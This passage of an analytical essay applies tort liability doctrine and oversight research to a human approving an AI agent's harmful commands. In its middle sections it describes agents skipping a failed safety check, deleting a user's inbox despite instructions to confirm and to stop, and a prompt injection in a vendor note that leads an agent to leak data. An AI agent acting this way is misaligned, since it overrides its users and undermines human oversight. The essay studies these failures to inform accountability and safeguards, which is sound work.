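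Who pays depends on whether liability is several or joint and several. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Australia has legislation of this kind. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $40,000 from any one of the three. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes the Pennsylvania version, in which a plaintiff could recover the entire judgment from one wrongdoer but could not then pursue the others for more. A defendant who has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution.

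The choice matters most when a liable party cannot pay. The table's assumptions are that the engineer was the last wrongdoer and that, under joint liability, the firm and the provider divide any unpaid share in proportion to their fault.

| Rule | Engineer pays | Firm pays | Provider pays | Client recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last wrongdoer, all can pay | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Last wrongdoer, engineer cannot pay | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
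| Several liability, all can pay | $8,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $40,000 |
| Several liability, engineer cannot pay | $0 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 |
| Joint and several, engineer cannot pay | $0 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |

The last-wrongdoer rule is the worst for the client as well as the engineer, because the client has to collect from the person least likely to have $40,000. An employer is usually liable for its staff's carelessness, so the firm would probably pay the engineer's share too. The figures show how the fault is divided, not whose insurer pays.

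Joint liability protects the client, but it does not always match payment to control. If the hosting firm went bankrupt, the client could demand all $40,000 from the engineer. Even if the provider then contributed in proportion to its fault, the engineer would still pay $16,000, twice the share the jury set. Several liability would limit the engineer's payment to $8,000 but leave the client $20,000 short. Neither rule can shift the bankrupt firm's share to the party that had the most control.

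Another possibility is to divide an unpaid share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. Suppose the client was 20% at fault, the engineer 20%, the firm 40% and the provider 20%. If the engineer cannot pay $8,000, the client absorbs $2,000 of it and recovers $30,000 instead of $32,000. A letter in the Alaska Legislature's file on a bill from the late 1970s objected to a proposal of this kind, on the ground that other jurisdictions did not make the injured party bear part of an insolvent wrongdoer's share.

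### Objections to percentages

No one could prove from the hosting firm's logs that the engineer's share of the fault was 20% and not 25%. In 1869 California's judges thought this kind of uncertainty ruled out dividing fault at all, because the law had "no standard" for measuring each party's contribution. In *Li* their successors conceded that hard facts could make the task perplexing and that jurors might be tempted to average their guesses, but they said the difficulty could be overcome. Judges could give juries guidelines and require special verdicts, in which the jury answers specific questions instead of only naming a winner. In *Daly* the Supreme Court of California later pointed to a form already used in maritime cases. The jury decides whether the defect contributed to the injury, whether the plaintiff's negligence did too, what percentage of fault to assign to the plaintiff, and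 what the total damages are. The judge then reduces the damages by the plaintiff's percentage.

This is a fairly good answer, because the alternative is not more precise. A jury that misjudges a share by ten percentage points puts $4,000 of the client's loss on the wrong party, while a court that misidentifies the last wrongdoer misplaces the whole loss. But most claims never reach a jury. Steele cites a 1984 British survey in which legal advisers reported that around half of settlements included a reduction for the victim's possible fault. Insurers and lawyers negotiated those reductions, and could use the threat of a finding of fault in bargaining. An engineer negotiating against a provider's lawyers might end up with a share that no jury would have chosen.

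Absent parties are a harder problem. Suppose the client cannot sue the provider, perhaps because the provider is in another country, and the jury divides the whole loss between the firm and the engineer. If the jury keeps the ratio of 50 to 20, the firm owes about $28,570 and the engineer about $11,430. The engineer owes over $3,400 more than before, despite having done nothing worse. If the jury instead assigns 30% to the missing provider, the client cannot recover that $12,000 under several liability. The Supreme Court of California recognised that juries would find it difficult to judge relative fault with someone missing, and that their findings would not bind the absent party in a later case. Because the problem didn't arise in Li's case, the majority left it to trial judges and later decisions. That was reasonable for a court, but it doesn't answer the objection.

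A jury may also put most of the fault on the approver. In 2025 a Florida jury did this to the driver in a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system, assigning Tesla a third of the blame. *Li* doesn't rule this out, and offers only the same guidelines and special verdicts to keep jurors on the right question. If a jury assigned the engineer 80%, the firm and the provider would still owe $8,000 between them, rather than nothing under the last-wrongdoer rule. The special verdict would also record the 80%, so a judge could ask what evidence supports it. But if jurors think that the person who clicked "approve" is the one who really did it, comparative fault will let them assign shares of fault on that basis.

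### How far the analogy goes

The history from *Butterfield* to *Li* is mostly about careless victims. It closely fits the dispute in which the freelance programmer carelessly approves a coding agent's bad command, then sues the provider for its earlier mistakes. Under contributory negligence, the programmer's negligence claim fails, and last clear chance does not help because the programmer had the later opportunity to prevent the harm. Under pure comparative fault, the programmer recovers reduced damages.

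Most disputes about sign-offs at organisations, however, involve several possible wrongdoers and an outside victim who did nothing careless. Last clear chance never governed that situation. In *Arizona's Last Clear Chance Doctrine*, a law review comment from the early 1960s, Mortensen tests the rule by supposing that the same two careless parties injure an innocent bystander instead. Courts that considered such cases refused to use last clear chance to choose between the wrongdoers. Mortensen concluded that the rule was an exception to contributory negligence and had never really been a way of finding the cause of an accident.

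The law at sea was similar. Steele describes an 1888 case in which two ships collided through the fault of both, drowning a passenger and a crew member on one of them. Neither victim was at fault, so claims for their deaths could succeed in full against the other ship. A blameless hosting client could likewise have sued both the firm and the engineer long before any court compared percentages of fault.

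Courts had largely given up the last-wrongdoer defence decades before comparative fault arrived, so comparative fault was not what stopped accident law from making the last person pay for a stranger's loss. But cases brought by outside victims still lacked a good way to divide the damages between wrongdoers afterwards. England had no general legislation on contribution between wrongdoers until 1935, so who paid could depend heavily on whom the victim sued.

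Only the part of the argument about fault survives. Most judges stopped deciding cases by the order of events once they could divide the loss. There is even less reason to decide that way between an approver, a deployer and a provider, because nobody has to choose only one of them. The engineer's position at the end of the chain may justify a large share of the fault if the engineer knew what the command would do, and a small share or none if the prompt hid it.

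Courts apply these rules to claims for damages, but a sign-off can also determine who is blamed inside a firm, where no one has to assign percentages. The hosting firm could pay half of a client's loss because it left deletion unrestricted, and then dismiss the engineer for approving the command.

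## What control an approver needs and how much approvers have

Whether it would be fair to dismiss the hosting engineer depends largely on how much control the engineer had over the seven deletions. To foresee and prevent a harm, an approver needs relevant information, the competence to understand it, enough time, the authority to refuse, a refusal that would prevent the harm, and freedom from penalty for refusing. Most of these come in degrees, and a serious shortage of one can make the others useless.

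### Six conditions

An approver who sees only the agent's own summary inherits the agent's mistakes. If the agent has mistaken a client's live database for an abandoned one, the summary will contain the same mistake. Anthropic faced this problem when it built an automated checker to stand in for human approvers of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision.

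The exact command may not give an approver enough information either. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the command doesn't reveal the problem, which lies several steps earlier in how the agent made the file.

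In their experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 proposals, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe proposals. That fell to 43.3% with the exact details of the command, and to 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. Even on the screen that assembled the facts in the log into a statement of what the action would do, volunteers approved 24.2%. That last improvement is uncertain, since the 95% interval around the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The analysis was also exploratory, but more information does seem to help.

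An approver also needs the competence to judge an action, in addition to information and time. Suppose an accountant covers for the engineer for a week. The screen might list every table that a command will erase, and the accountant might have all afternoon to read it, but still be unable to tell that one of the tables holds live orders. People in that position tend to defer to the machine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, and that adding explanations does not reliably help.

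Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes measuring it by how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification and then received AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The rate of switching to follow wrong advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Training may explain the gap, though cadets differ from the public in other ways too.

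Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Ten correct suggestions were enough to build this trust, and the hosting engineer sees about 5,000 proposals for every dangerous one.

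Time is harder to assess, because how much an approver needs depends on the screen. Suppose the engineer has to clear 60 proposals in a ten-minute maintenance window. Ten seconds each might be plenty for some actions. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who reviewed every action of a simulated personal assistant spent about eight seconds on each and still blocked most of the actions that nobody had asked for. The prompt described those actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, in plain language. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had to relate an action to its history, and took a median of 33.2 seconds on the most effective screen. At that pace, the hosting engineer's 200 daily proposals would take an hour and 51 minutes, compared with 33 minutes at ten seconds each. Research on whether time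 pressure itself increases automation bias is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*.

In some cases, the approver has too little time to respond. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car with an employee at the wheel killed a pedestrian. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but first warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left. That is roughly human reaction time, so nobody could have used the warning. But the driver had been looking down for the last six seconds, and might have seen the pedestrian without a warning by watching the road.

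An approver can have a "deny" button and still lack the authority to refuse. For example, an engineer might be able to object to a deletion, but the job runs anyway unless a manager in another time zone upholds the objection within an hour. The manager then has the authority to stop a command that only the engineer has seen. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites other researchers' term for this situation, a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody has both the authority to make a decision and the capacity to make it well.

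Even when an approver is authorised to refuse, refusing may not prevent the harm. Suppose the engineer rejects a delete command, and the agent, still trying to free disk space, runs a clean-up script that needs no approval and erases the same files. Agents do look for ways round obstacles. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent's attempt to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent then tried again with an option that skipped the check. In a worse case that Yan cites, a safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

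The last condition is that approvers can refuse without being penalised. If the hosting firm ranks its engineers by how few jobs they hold up, each refusal is certain to hurt the engineer's ranking but has only a small chance of saving a client's data. The engineer still has some control, because a brave person could refuse and accept the bad ranking, but the firm has made that control harder to use. Even small deterrents seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A threat to someone's job would presumably have a larger effect, though the experiment did not test one.

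By these standards the hosting engineer probably has the competence and the authority, and a refusal would stop the action. But the engineer lacks information and time, and other people decided how much of each the job would provide.

### Other accounts of human control

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control over a whole system, in a theory that Baum and colleagues build on. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

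Tracking is a good test of a sign-off. A client's continued use of a database is a reason not to delete it. If the prompt looks the same whether the database is live or abandoned, and the engineer would approve the deletion either way, then the deletion does not depend on that reason, and tracking fails even though a human approved the action.

Later work on the theory distinguishes proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans and values. A self-driving car might brake and merge correctly but fail to follow its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. An approver who checks one command at a time can easily miss a distal reason in the same way. A dozen small deletions may each be harmless but together leave a client with no usable copy of its records. Baum and colleagues argue that this limits what approving single actions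 can achieve with agents. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing the overall pattern may reveal the harm only after it has happened.

The tracing test is easier to satisfy, because the person who understands the system need not be the approver. The hosting firm's head of infrastructure might qualify, so the firm's system could pass even if the engineer had no real control over a given deletion. The six conditions are stricter in this respect, since meeting them depends on whether the engineer could have prevented that deletion.

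Chiodo and colleagues also summarise Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the goals of oversight. The six conditions cover most of these but leave out good intentions. An engineer who let a deletion through out of spite would have had full control and misused it, which is a reason for more blame.

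Chiodo and colleagues' own account is more formal and comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. They treat the machine as a program that can pause to consult an outside source, called an oracle, and the human plays the oracle. A question to the human counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. An emergency stop does not count as an output. This gives three arrangements:

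| Arrangement | Real queries | Mathematical counterpart | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | A total function, which the machine computes without the human's help | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | A many-one reduction | The driver chooses among several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps without limit | A Turing reduction | The driver helps plan the trip from the start |

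Under this definition, a prompt that offers only "allow" or "deny" is trivial monitoring if a refusal ends the job. The word "trivial" somewhat understates the approver's role, since refusing one deletion could save $40,000 of a client's data. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role, but their categories measure how far a person shapes the machine's output, not how much harm the person can prevent.

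The categories also depend on what happens after a refusal. If the agent responds by trying another method, the engineer's answer does affect the output, and a series of such prompts becomes an involved interaction, even though the engineer may understand no more than before. Chiodo and colleagues warn that many small interactions can hide superficial engagement.

They link each arrangement to typical failures. People who can only stop a machine are prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage. When a human makes a single decision at the end, a confusing screen or too little time can lead to a mistake that nothing later catches. Involved interaction gives the human the most power but makes roles less clear, and biases can build up over many decisions.

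Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off. Frequent interaction makes it easier to explain how a system reached its result, but harder to say whose contribution caused a failure. With one sign-off at the end, the human's contribution is easy to identify. But the dispute is about whether the engineer who clicked "approve" could have known what would follow, and having a single sign-off doesn't resolve that.

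### How often approvers catch a dangerous action

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. The most direct evidence on how well approvers perform comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt.

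Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a human had approved. Humans blocked only six that the checker allowed.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to justify making its own checker the default. The testers also had little reason to protect an environment that wasn't theirs, and an engineer who looks after real client data might be more careful. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same at the start.

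Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. As with the hosting engineer's refusal rate, we can't conclude much from this figure alone. Users' responses to plans are more informative, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people do object when they have something substantial to consider. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners likewise varied how closely they watched an agent depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or busy they were.

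Yan's experiment gives a more favourable picture of approvers. It involved 113 people who did not work in software, 34 of whom had to approve or deny all 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. Of the seven, they were least likely to approve a public post about the user's travels (21% did) and most likely to approve a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight (88% did). Many of them may have thought the call was a good idea, so the 59.6% probably understates how well they noticed what the agent was doing.

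| Reviewers | Harmful or unrequested proposals | Share of those caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short description | 1 in 2 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, assembled consequences | 1 in 2 | 75.8% |
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| The hosting engineer (hypothetical) | 1 in 5,000 | 30% |

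The tasks and people in the table differ too much to isolate a cause. Still, the real experiment with the lowest rate was the one where danger was rare, and there is independent evidence that rarity matters.

### Rare dangers in a long queue

Psychologists have studied rare targets for about two decades, mostly in tasks that resemble screening airport baggage or reading medical scans. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more. Professional screeners and radiologists show much the same pattern as novices. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an older study in which people comparing faces missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched,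 and nearly half when only 10% were.

People mainly start to demand more evidence before they call something a target, rather than losing the ability to tell a target from a harmless item. This is understandable at a checkpoint. On the screen that worked best in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers refused most of the unsafe proposals but also 17 of 120 harmless ones. At those rates, the hosting engineer would catch seven or eight of the ten dangerous deletions but would also refuse about 7,080 harmless proposals a year, or 28 every working day. For each refusal that saved a client's data, more than 900 would be mistakes. Colleagues would complain, and the engineer would probably learn to approve more.

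Feedback seems to drive much of this learning. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect of rarity was strong when people were told after each decision whether they were right, and weak or absent when they weren't told. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people became more inclined to see the rare category. The hosting engineer gets some feedback, since almost every approval turns out fine. But news of a lost database may take weeks to arrive, and may never reach the engineer who approved the deletion.

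Adding more reviewers does not necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking a majority vote increased the miss rate, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

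If three reviewers make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Three engineers who each caught 30% of the dangerous deletions would catch only 21.6% by majority vote. Letting any one of them block a proposal would raise the figure to 65.7%. But that assumes their mistakes are independent, and Epping and colleagues argue that people who face the same low rate of danger tend to make the same mistakes.

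Compared with these results, three catches in ten may be too high an estimate for the hosting engineer. Suppose that each day's 200 proposals form one session and that danger is equally likely at any point. A quarter of the dangerous deletions would then fall among the first 50 proposals and three quarters among the rest. If the engineer caught 17% of the early ones and 5% of the later ones, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, the engineer would catch an average of 0.8 a year. An engineer protecting real clients would have to do nearly four times as well to catch three. The laboratory studies that Caruso and colleagues analysed are also far from the engineer's conditions, because they had targets in 1% to 30% of trials, while only 0.02% of the proposals the engineer reviews are dangerous.

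### What code review catches

Code review is an older kind of sign-off, in which a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it joins the shared code. Farrag and Saber summarise studies of it from before AI agents existed. Of 570 review comments at Microsoft, only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. In another single-company study, about 15% of comments concerned possible defects and at least 50% concerned maintainability.

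These numbers describe what reviewers comment on, not what share of the defects they find. A reviewer could catch every serious bug and still write mostly about untidy code. Better evidence comes from three open-source projects, where components had more defects after release if their changes received little review, including changes that someone approved without discussion. Neglected components may have more defects for other reasons too, but the pattern fits what we would expect if attentive review works and approval alone does not.

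The approval itself is little evidence of which of these took place. As Farrag and Saber point out, it records that someone with authority performed an act, not what that person understood. They cite the phrase "ritual review" for approvals that no longer reflect understanding. The hosting firm's records would contain the same entry whether the engineer had studied the deletion or approved it without scrutiny.

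### What successful reviewers have

Human review sometimes stops an agent. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer rejected malicious code that an agent had tried to add to an open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Code users reject many of its plans. Most participants in Yan's study refused to let an assistant read private messages or announce the user's travels.

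In these cases the reviewers could see what they were asked to accept. A plan sets out a whole course of action, and the consequence of "post publicly that the user is traveling" is clear from the wording. A shell command often shows neither the whole course of action nor its consequence. Hossain and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since unsafe approvals fell as the screen showed people more of the context.

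The reviewers also had some reason to expect trouble. Open-source maintainers receive code from strangers and know some of it will be bad. Yan's participants met an unrequested action every two or three prompts, while the hosting engineer meets a dangerous one about every five weeks.

Refusing probably caused fewer problems as well. Rejecting a plan before work begins wastes little effort, and a maintainer can usually leave a doubtful contribution alone until somebody explains it. But refusing a command halfway through a job may leave the approver with a broken job to repair.

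None of this guarantees success. Even with the full log or the assembled consequences, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 7 of the 30 unsafe proposals that depended on a chain of earlier steps. In an earlier test, Anthropic's automated checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, often because the checker treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic says the checker is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Deleting a client's database is such a change, but the hosting engineer sees that proposal in the same format as the other 199 that day and has the same ten seconds to decide.

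## Who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost

The hosting engineer would catch more dangerous deletions by spending longer on each proposal. But a ten-second review is not necessarily careless, because the engineer's time costs money and someone else might have prevented the same losses for less.

### The Hand test

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998), his opinion was the first to use an explicit cost-benefit analysis to assign liability for an accident. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, writes the test as *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of injury and *L* is the size of the loss. A person who skipped a precaution is negligent if its burden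 was smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Harvard's *Legal Theory* gives the example of switching off a hair dryer after use, which takes so little effort that it is worth doing even if the risk of a fire is tiny.

Suppose an engineer whose time costs $80 an hour spends ten seconds reviewing each of an AI agent's proposals and catches 30% of dangerous deletions. A careful three-minute review would catch 80%. The extra 170 seconds would cost about $3.78 per proposal. If one proposal in 5,000 would destroy data worth $40,000, the careful review would save an expected 1/5,000 × (0.8 − 0.3) × $40,000, or $4.00, per proposal. The engineer fails the Hand test because the careful review would cost about 22 cents less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

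No single engineer could work this way, though. Reviewing 50,000 proposals a year for three minutes each takes 2,500 hours, and a person working eight hours a day has only about 2,000. The firm would have to hire someone to share the work, so even the precaution the engineer seems to have neglected is partly the firm's to take.

### Four ways to run the checkpoint

The firm can also spend $30,000 a year on restricting deletion and keeping backups. We assume this prevents nine of the ten losses. If the engineer catches the same proportion of the remaining danger, the yearly costs, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, are as follows.

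| Arrangement | Cost of review | Cost of restriction | Expected remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review | 139 hours × $80 = $11,000 | $0 | 7 × $40,000 = $280,000 | $291,000 |
| Careful review | 2,500 hours × $80 = $200,000 | $0 | 2 × $40,000 = $80,000 | $280,000 |
| Restriction with quick review | $11,000 | $30,000 | 0.7 × $40,000 = $28,000 | $69,000 |
| Restriction with careful review | $200,000 | $30,000 | 0.2 × $40,000 = $8,000 | $238,000 |

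Restricting deletion is worth the cost however carefully the engineer reviews the proposals. It prevents $252,000 of losses a year if the engineer only glances at them, and $72,000 if the engineer studies them. Careful review is worth the cost only if the firm has not restricted deletion. With the restriction in place, the expected saving from the extra 170 seconds of review falls from $4.00 to 40 cents per proposal, but the engineer's time still costs $3.78. Requiring both would add a net cost of $169,000 a year compared with restriction alone, and save one more client's data every two years.

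A court that didn't ask whether the firm should have restricted the agent could therefore call the engineer negligent for a ten-second glance that would have been reasonable if the firm had spent $30,000 on the restriction. With the restriction in place, the glance saves $12,000 a year, only slightly more than the roughly $11,000 it costs. If the engineer caught only 8% of dangerous deletions, the rate suggested by Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, quick review would save just $3,200 and the firm would do better with no review.

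### The cheapest cost avoider

The Yale law professor Guido Calabresi called the party able to prevent a harm at the lowest cost the cheapest cost avoider. *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, a Spanish translation of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), shows how the Hand test can fail to hold this party liable. Suppose one person can prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the potential victim can prevent it for $50. If a careless victim recovers nothing, the first person may skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will either spend the $50 or lose the claim. The victim then prevents the accident, but for $45 more than necessary. The hosting firm can reason the same way if it expects the engineer to answer for every loss.

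Letting careless victims always recover damages would create the opposite problem, because a victim who could prevent the accident more cheaply than the injurer would have no reason to do so. Calabresi and Hirschoff conclude that under the Hand test, a victim's carelessness should bar the claim only when the victim could have prevented the accident more cheaply.

Calabresi defines the cheapest cost avoider as the party that someone bearing the loss, whoever that is, would find it most worthwhile to pay to behave differently. If the clients bore every loss, paying the firm $30,000 to restrict deletion would leave them $222,000 better off, compared with only $11,000 if they paid for careful review.

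One precaution can also prevent many accidents, so Calabresi and Hirschoff would divide its cost by the number it prevents. A $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident. By this measure, the restriction costs the hosting firm about $4,800 per loss prevented, and careful review costs about $37,800.

They want courts to leave these sums to the parties, however. Under their test for strict liability, a court decides only which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and then to act on the answer. That party pays for the accidents and can decide privately whether prevention is worthwhile. If one party is better at making the comparison and another at acting on it, the court has to weigh those advantages against each other.

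The engineer is badly placed to do either. Someone who sees one proposal at a time cannot easily tell how often the agent makes dangerous ones, and cannot buy backups after finding out. The firm has the logs and controls the permissions. It can also foresee that people will become careless at repetitive work. Visscher (2008) argues in *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim* that when this kind of carelessness is hard for workers to avoid, the employer should plan for it, for instance by rotating duties or installing devices that make dangerous use impossible.

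Whether the client could prevent the harm at the lowest cost depends on how much it knows and how much choice it has. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who doesn't know that an AI system is involved. The freelance programmer who installs a coding agent is more like the driver, while the hosting client is more like the patient. If an ordinary backup would have prevented the loss, the programmer could be the one who was able to avoid it at the lowest cost.

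There is also a case for choosing the provider. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that making a model understandable costs a developer much less than supervising an opaque one costs all its users together. Htin gives no figures, and the developer cannot know whether a particular client has a backup. But scale favours the provider. Suppose 1,000 similar firms use the same agent, and the provider could write clearer prompts for $2 million a year, or $2,000 per firm. If those prompts let the engineer catch eight in ten dangerous deletions at a glance, the hosting firm's lowest total cost would fall from $69,000 to about $51,000, including its share of the provider's cost.

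In that case both the provider and the firm should act, and looking for a single least-cost avoider would miss the best arrangement. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) applies the idea only to accidents where one party's care makes the other's unnecessary. In the hosting case, this is nearly true of restriction and careful review, but not of restriction and clearer prompts.

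### Care taken in sequence

By the time a dangerous proposal reaches the engineer, the firm has already made its mistake, and a different party may now be able to prevent the harm most easily. In Visscher's example, a driver about to leave a parked car can check the mirror more easily than everyone else can keep their distance from parked cars. Once the door has opened into the road, an approaching driver who can easily brake or swerve may be the one who can prevent the harm with the least effort, and we want that driver to do so no matter who created the danger.

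The engineer may also be able to prevent the harm at low cost. Suppose a proposal to delete databases includes one that somebody logged into an hour ago, and the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that it is live. Checking would take three minutes and cost $4, while the expected loss from not checking is $2,000. The engineer should check, even though the firm should have restricted deletion months ago. If the firm's mistake excused the engineer completely, nobody would have a legal reason to make the $4 check.

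But a rule that makes the later party pay for everything encourages the earlier party to leave the danger in place. Suppose an outside contractor approves the proposals and bears all the losses, while the firm pays $11,000 for the contractor's quick review. Restricting deletion would cost the firm another $30,000 and save it nothing, so the firm wouldn't do it. The contractor would then bear an extra $252,000 in losses unless it reviewed more carefully. Guttel (2007), in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, warns more generally that parties may choose their precautions to shift liability to others. An approval checkpoint could easily be such a precaution.

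A contractor who understood all this would charge for the time and losses that come with unrestricted deletion, which total at least $280,000. The firm would therefore find it cheaper to restrict deletion and pay a lower fee. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that bargaining would remove the waste if it cost nothing. But an employed engineer usually can't charge for each risk, and may not know that there are ten dangerous deletions a year.

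Economists have proposed several ways to make both parties careful. In *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, Shavell (1982) found that liability rules work well if they lead the second party to take the right care when, and only when, the first party has done so. For example, drivers who owed nothing to careless pedestrians would have less reason to slow down for them, and pedestrians who knew this would look before crossing. But a pedestrian who forgot to look would be in greater danger. Shavell adds that the result may not hold in an important extension of the model.

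Donald Wittman (Journal of Legal Studies, 1981) wanted both parties to keep their incentive to take care. Under his rule, marginal cost liability, as Visscher describes it, a careless first party pays for the extra care its mistake requires from the second party, and for any loss that happens despite that care. If the second party does not take the extra care, it pays for the loss. A hosting firm that left deletion unrestricted would owe $189,000 for the extra review time and $80,000 for the two deletions that careful review misses. With the $11,000 it already spends on quick review, its total would be $280,000, compared with $69,000 if it restricted deletion. The firm would therefore restrict deletion, and if it didn't, the approver would still have a reason to review carefully.

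Employment already does part of this, because the firm pays for the engineer's time. But that helps only if the firm provides the 2,500 hours. A firm that expects ten-second approvals and blames the engineer for the results pays for neither the restriction nor careful review.

Wittman's rule is hard to apply through lawsuits alone, because the first party should pay for the other party's extra care even when that care prevents the harm. He suggested fines, which could make a speeding driver pay for the trouble that other drivers must take. Where fines are not possible, Visscher thinks the next best rule may be comparative negligence, which divides the loss between the parties. Wittman had objected that this may leave one or both of them with too small a share to make them careful.

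The hosting figures illustrate his objection. If the engineer only glances at proposals, restricting deletion saves the firm money as long as the firm bears more than about 12% of the losses ($30,000 ÷ $252,000). If deletion were unrestricted, a contractor who supplied the review time would choose careful review only if the contractor bore more than 94% of the losses ($189,000 ÷ $200,000). These thresholds add up to more than 100%, so no division of the losses can meet both. That doesn't matter in this case, because careful review costs more than it saves once deletion is restricted, so only the firm's share has to be large enough. The 50% that a jury might assign to the firm would be ample.

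*A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability* (Cirace, 1992) reports that economists tend to let the earlier party assume that the later one will be careful, while lawyers expect a reasonable person to know that others are sometimes negligent. Cirace finds that the answer depends on what each party knows and when. If the later party knows that the earlier one has been careless, the earlier party has the advantage, because the later one must respond to the danger. If the earlier party can foresee that the later one will be careless, the later party has the advantage. This second case would apply to a hosting firm whose own logs show ten-second approvals, since the firm could foresee careless sign-offs.

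### When the approver is the cheapest avoider

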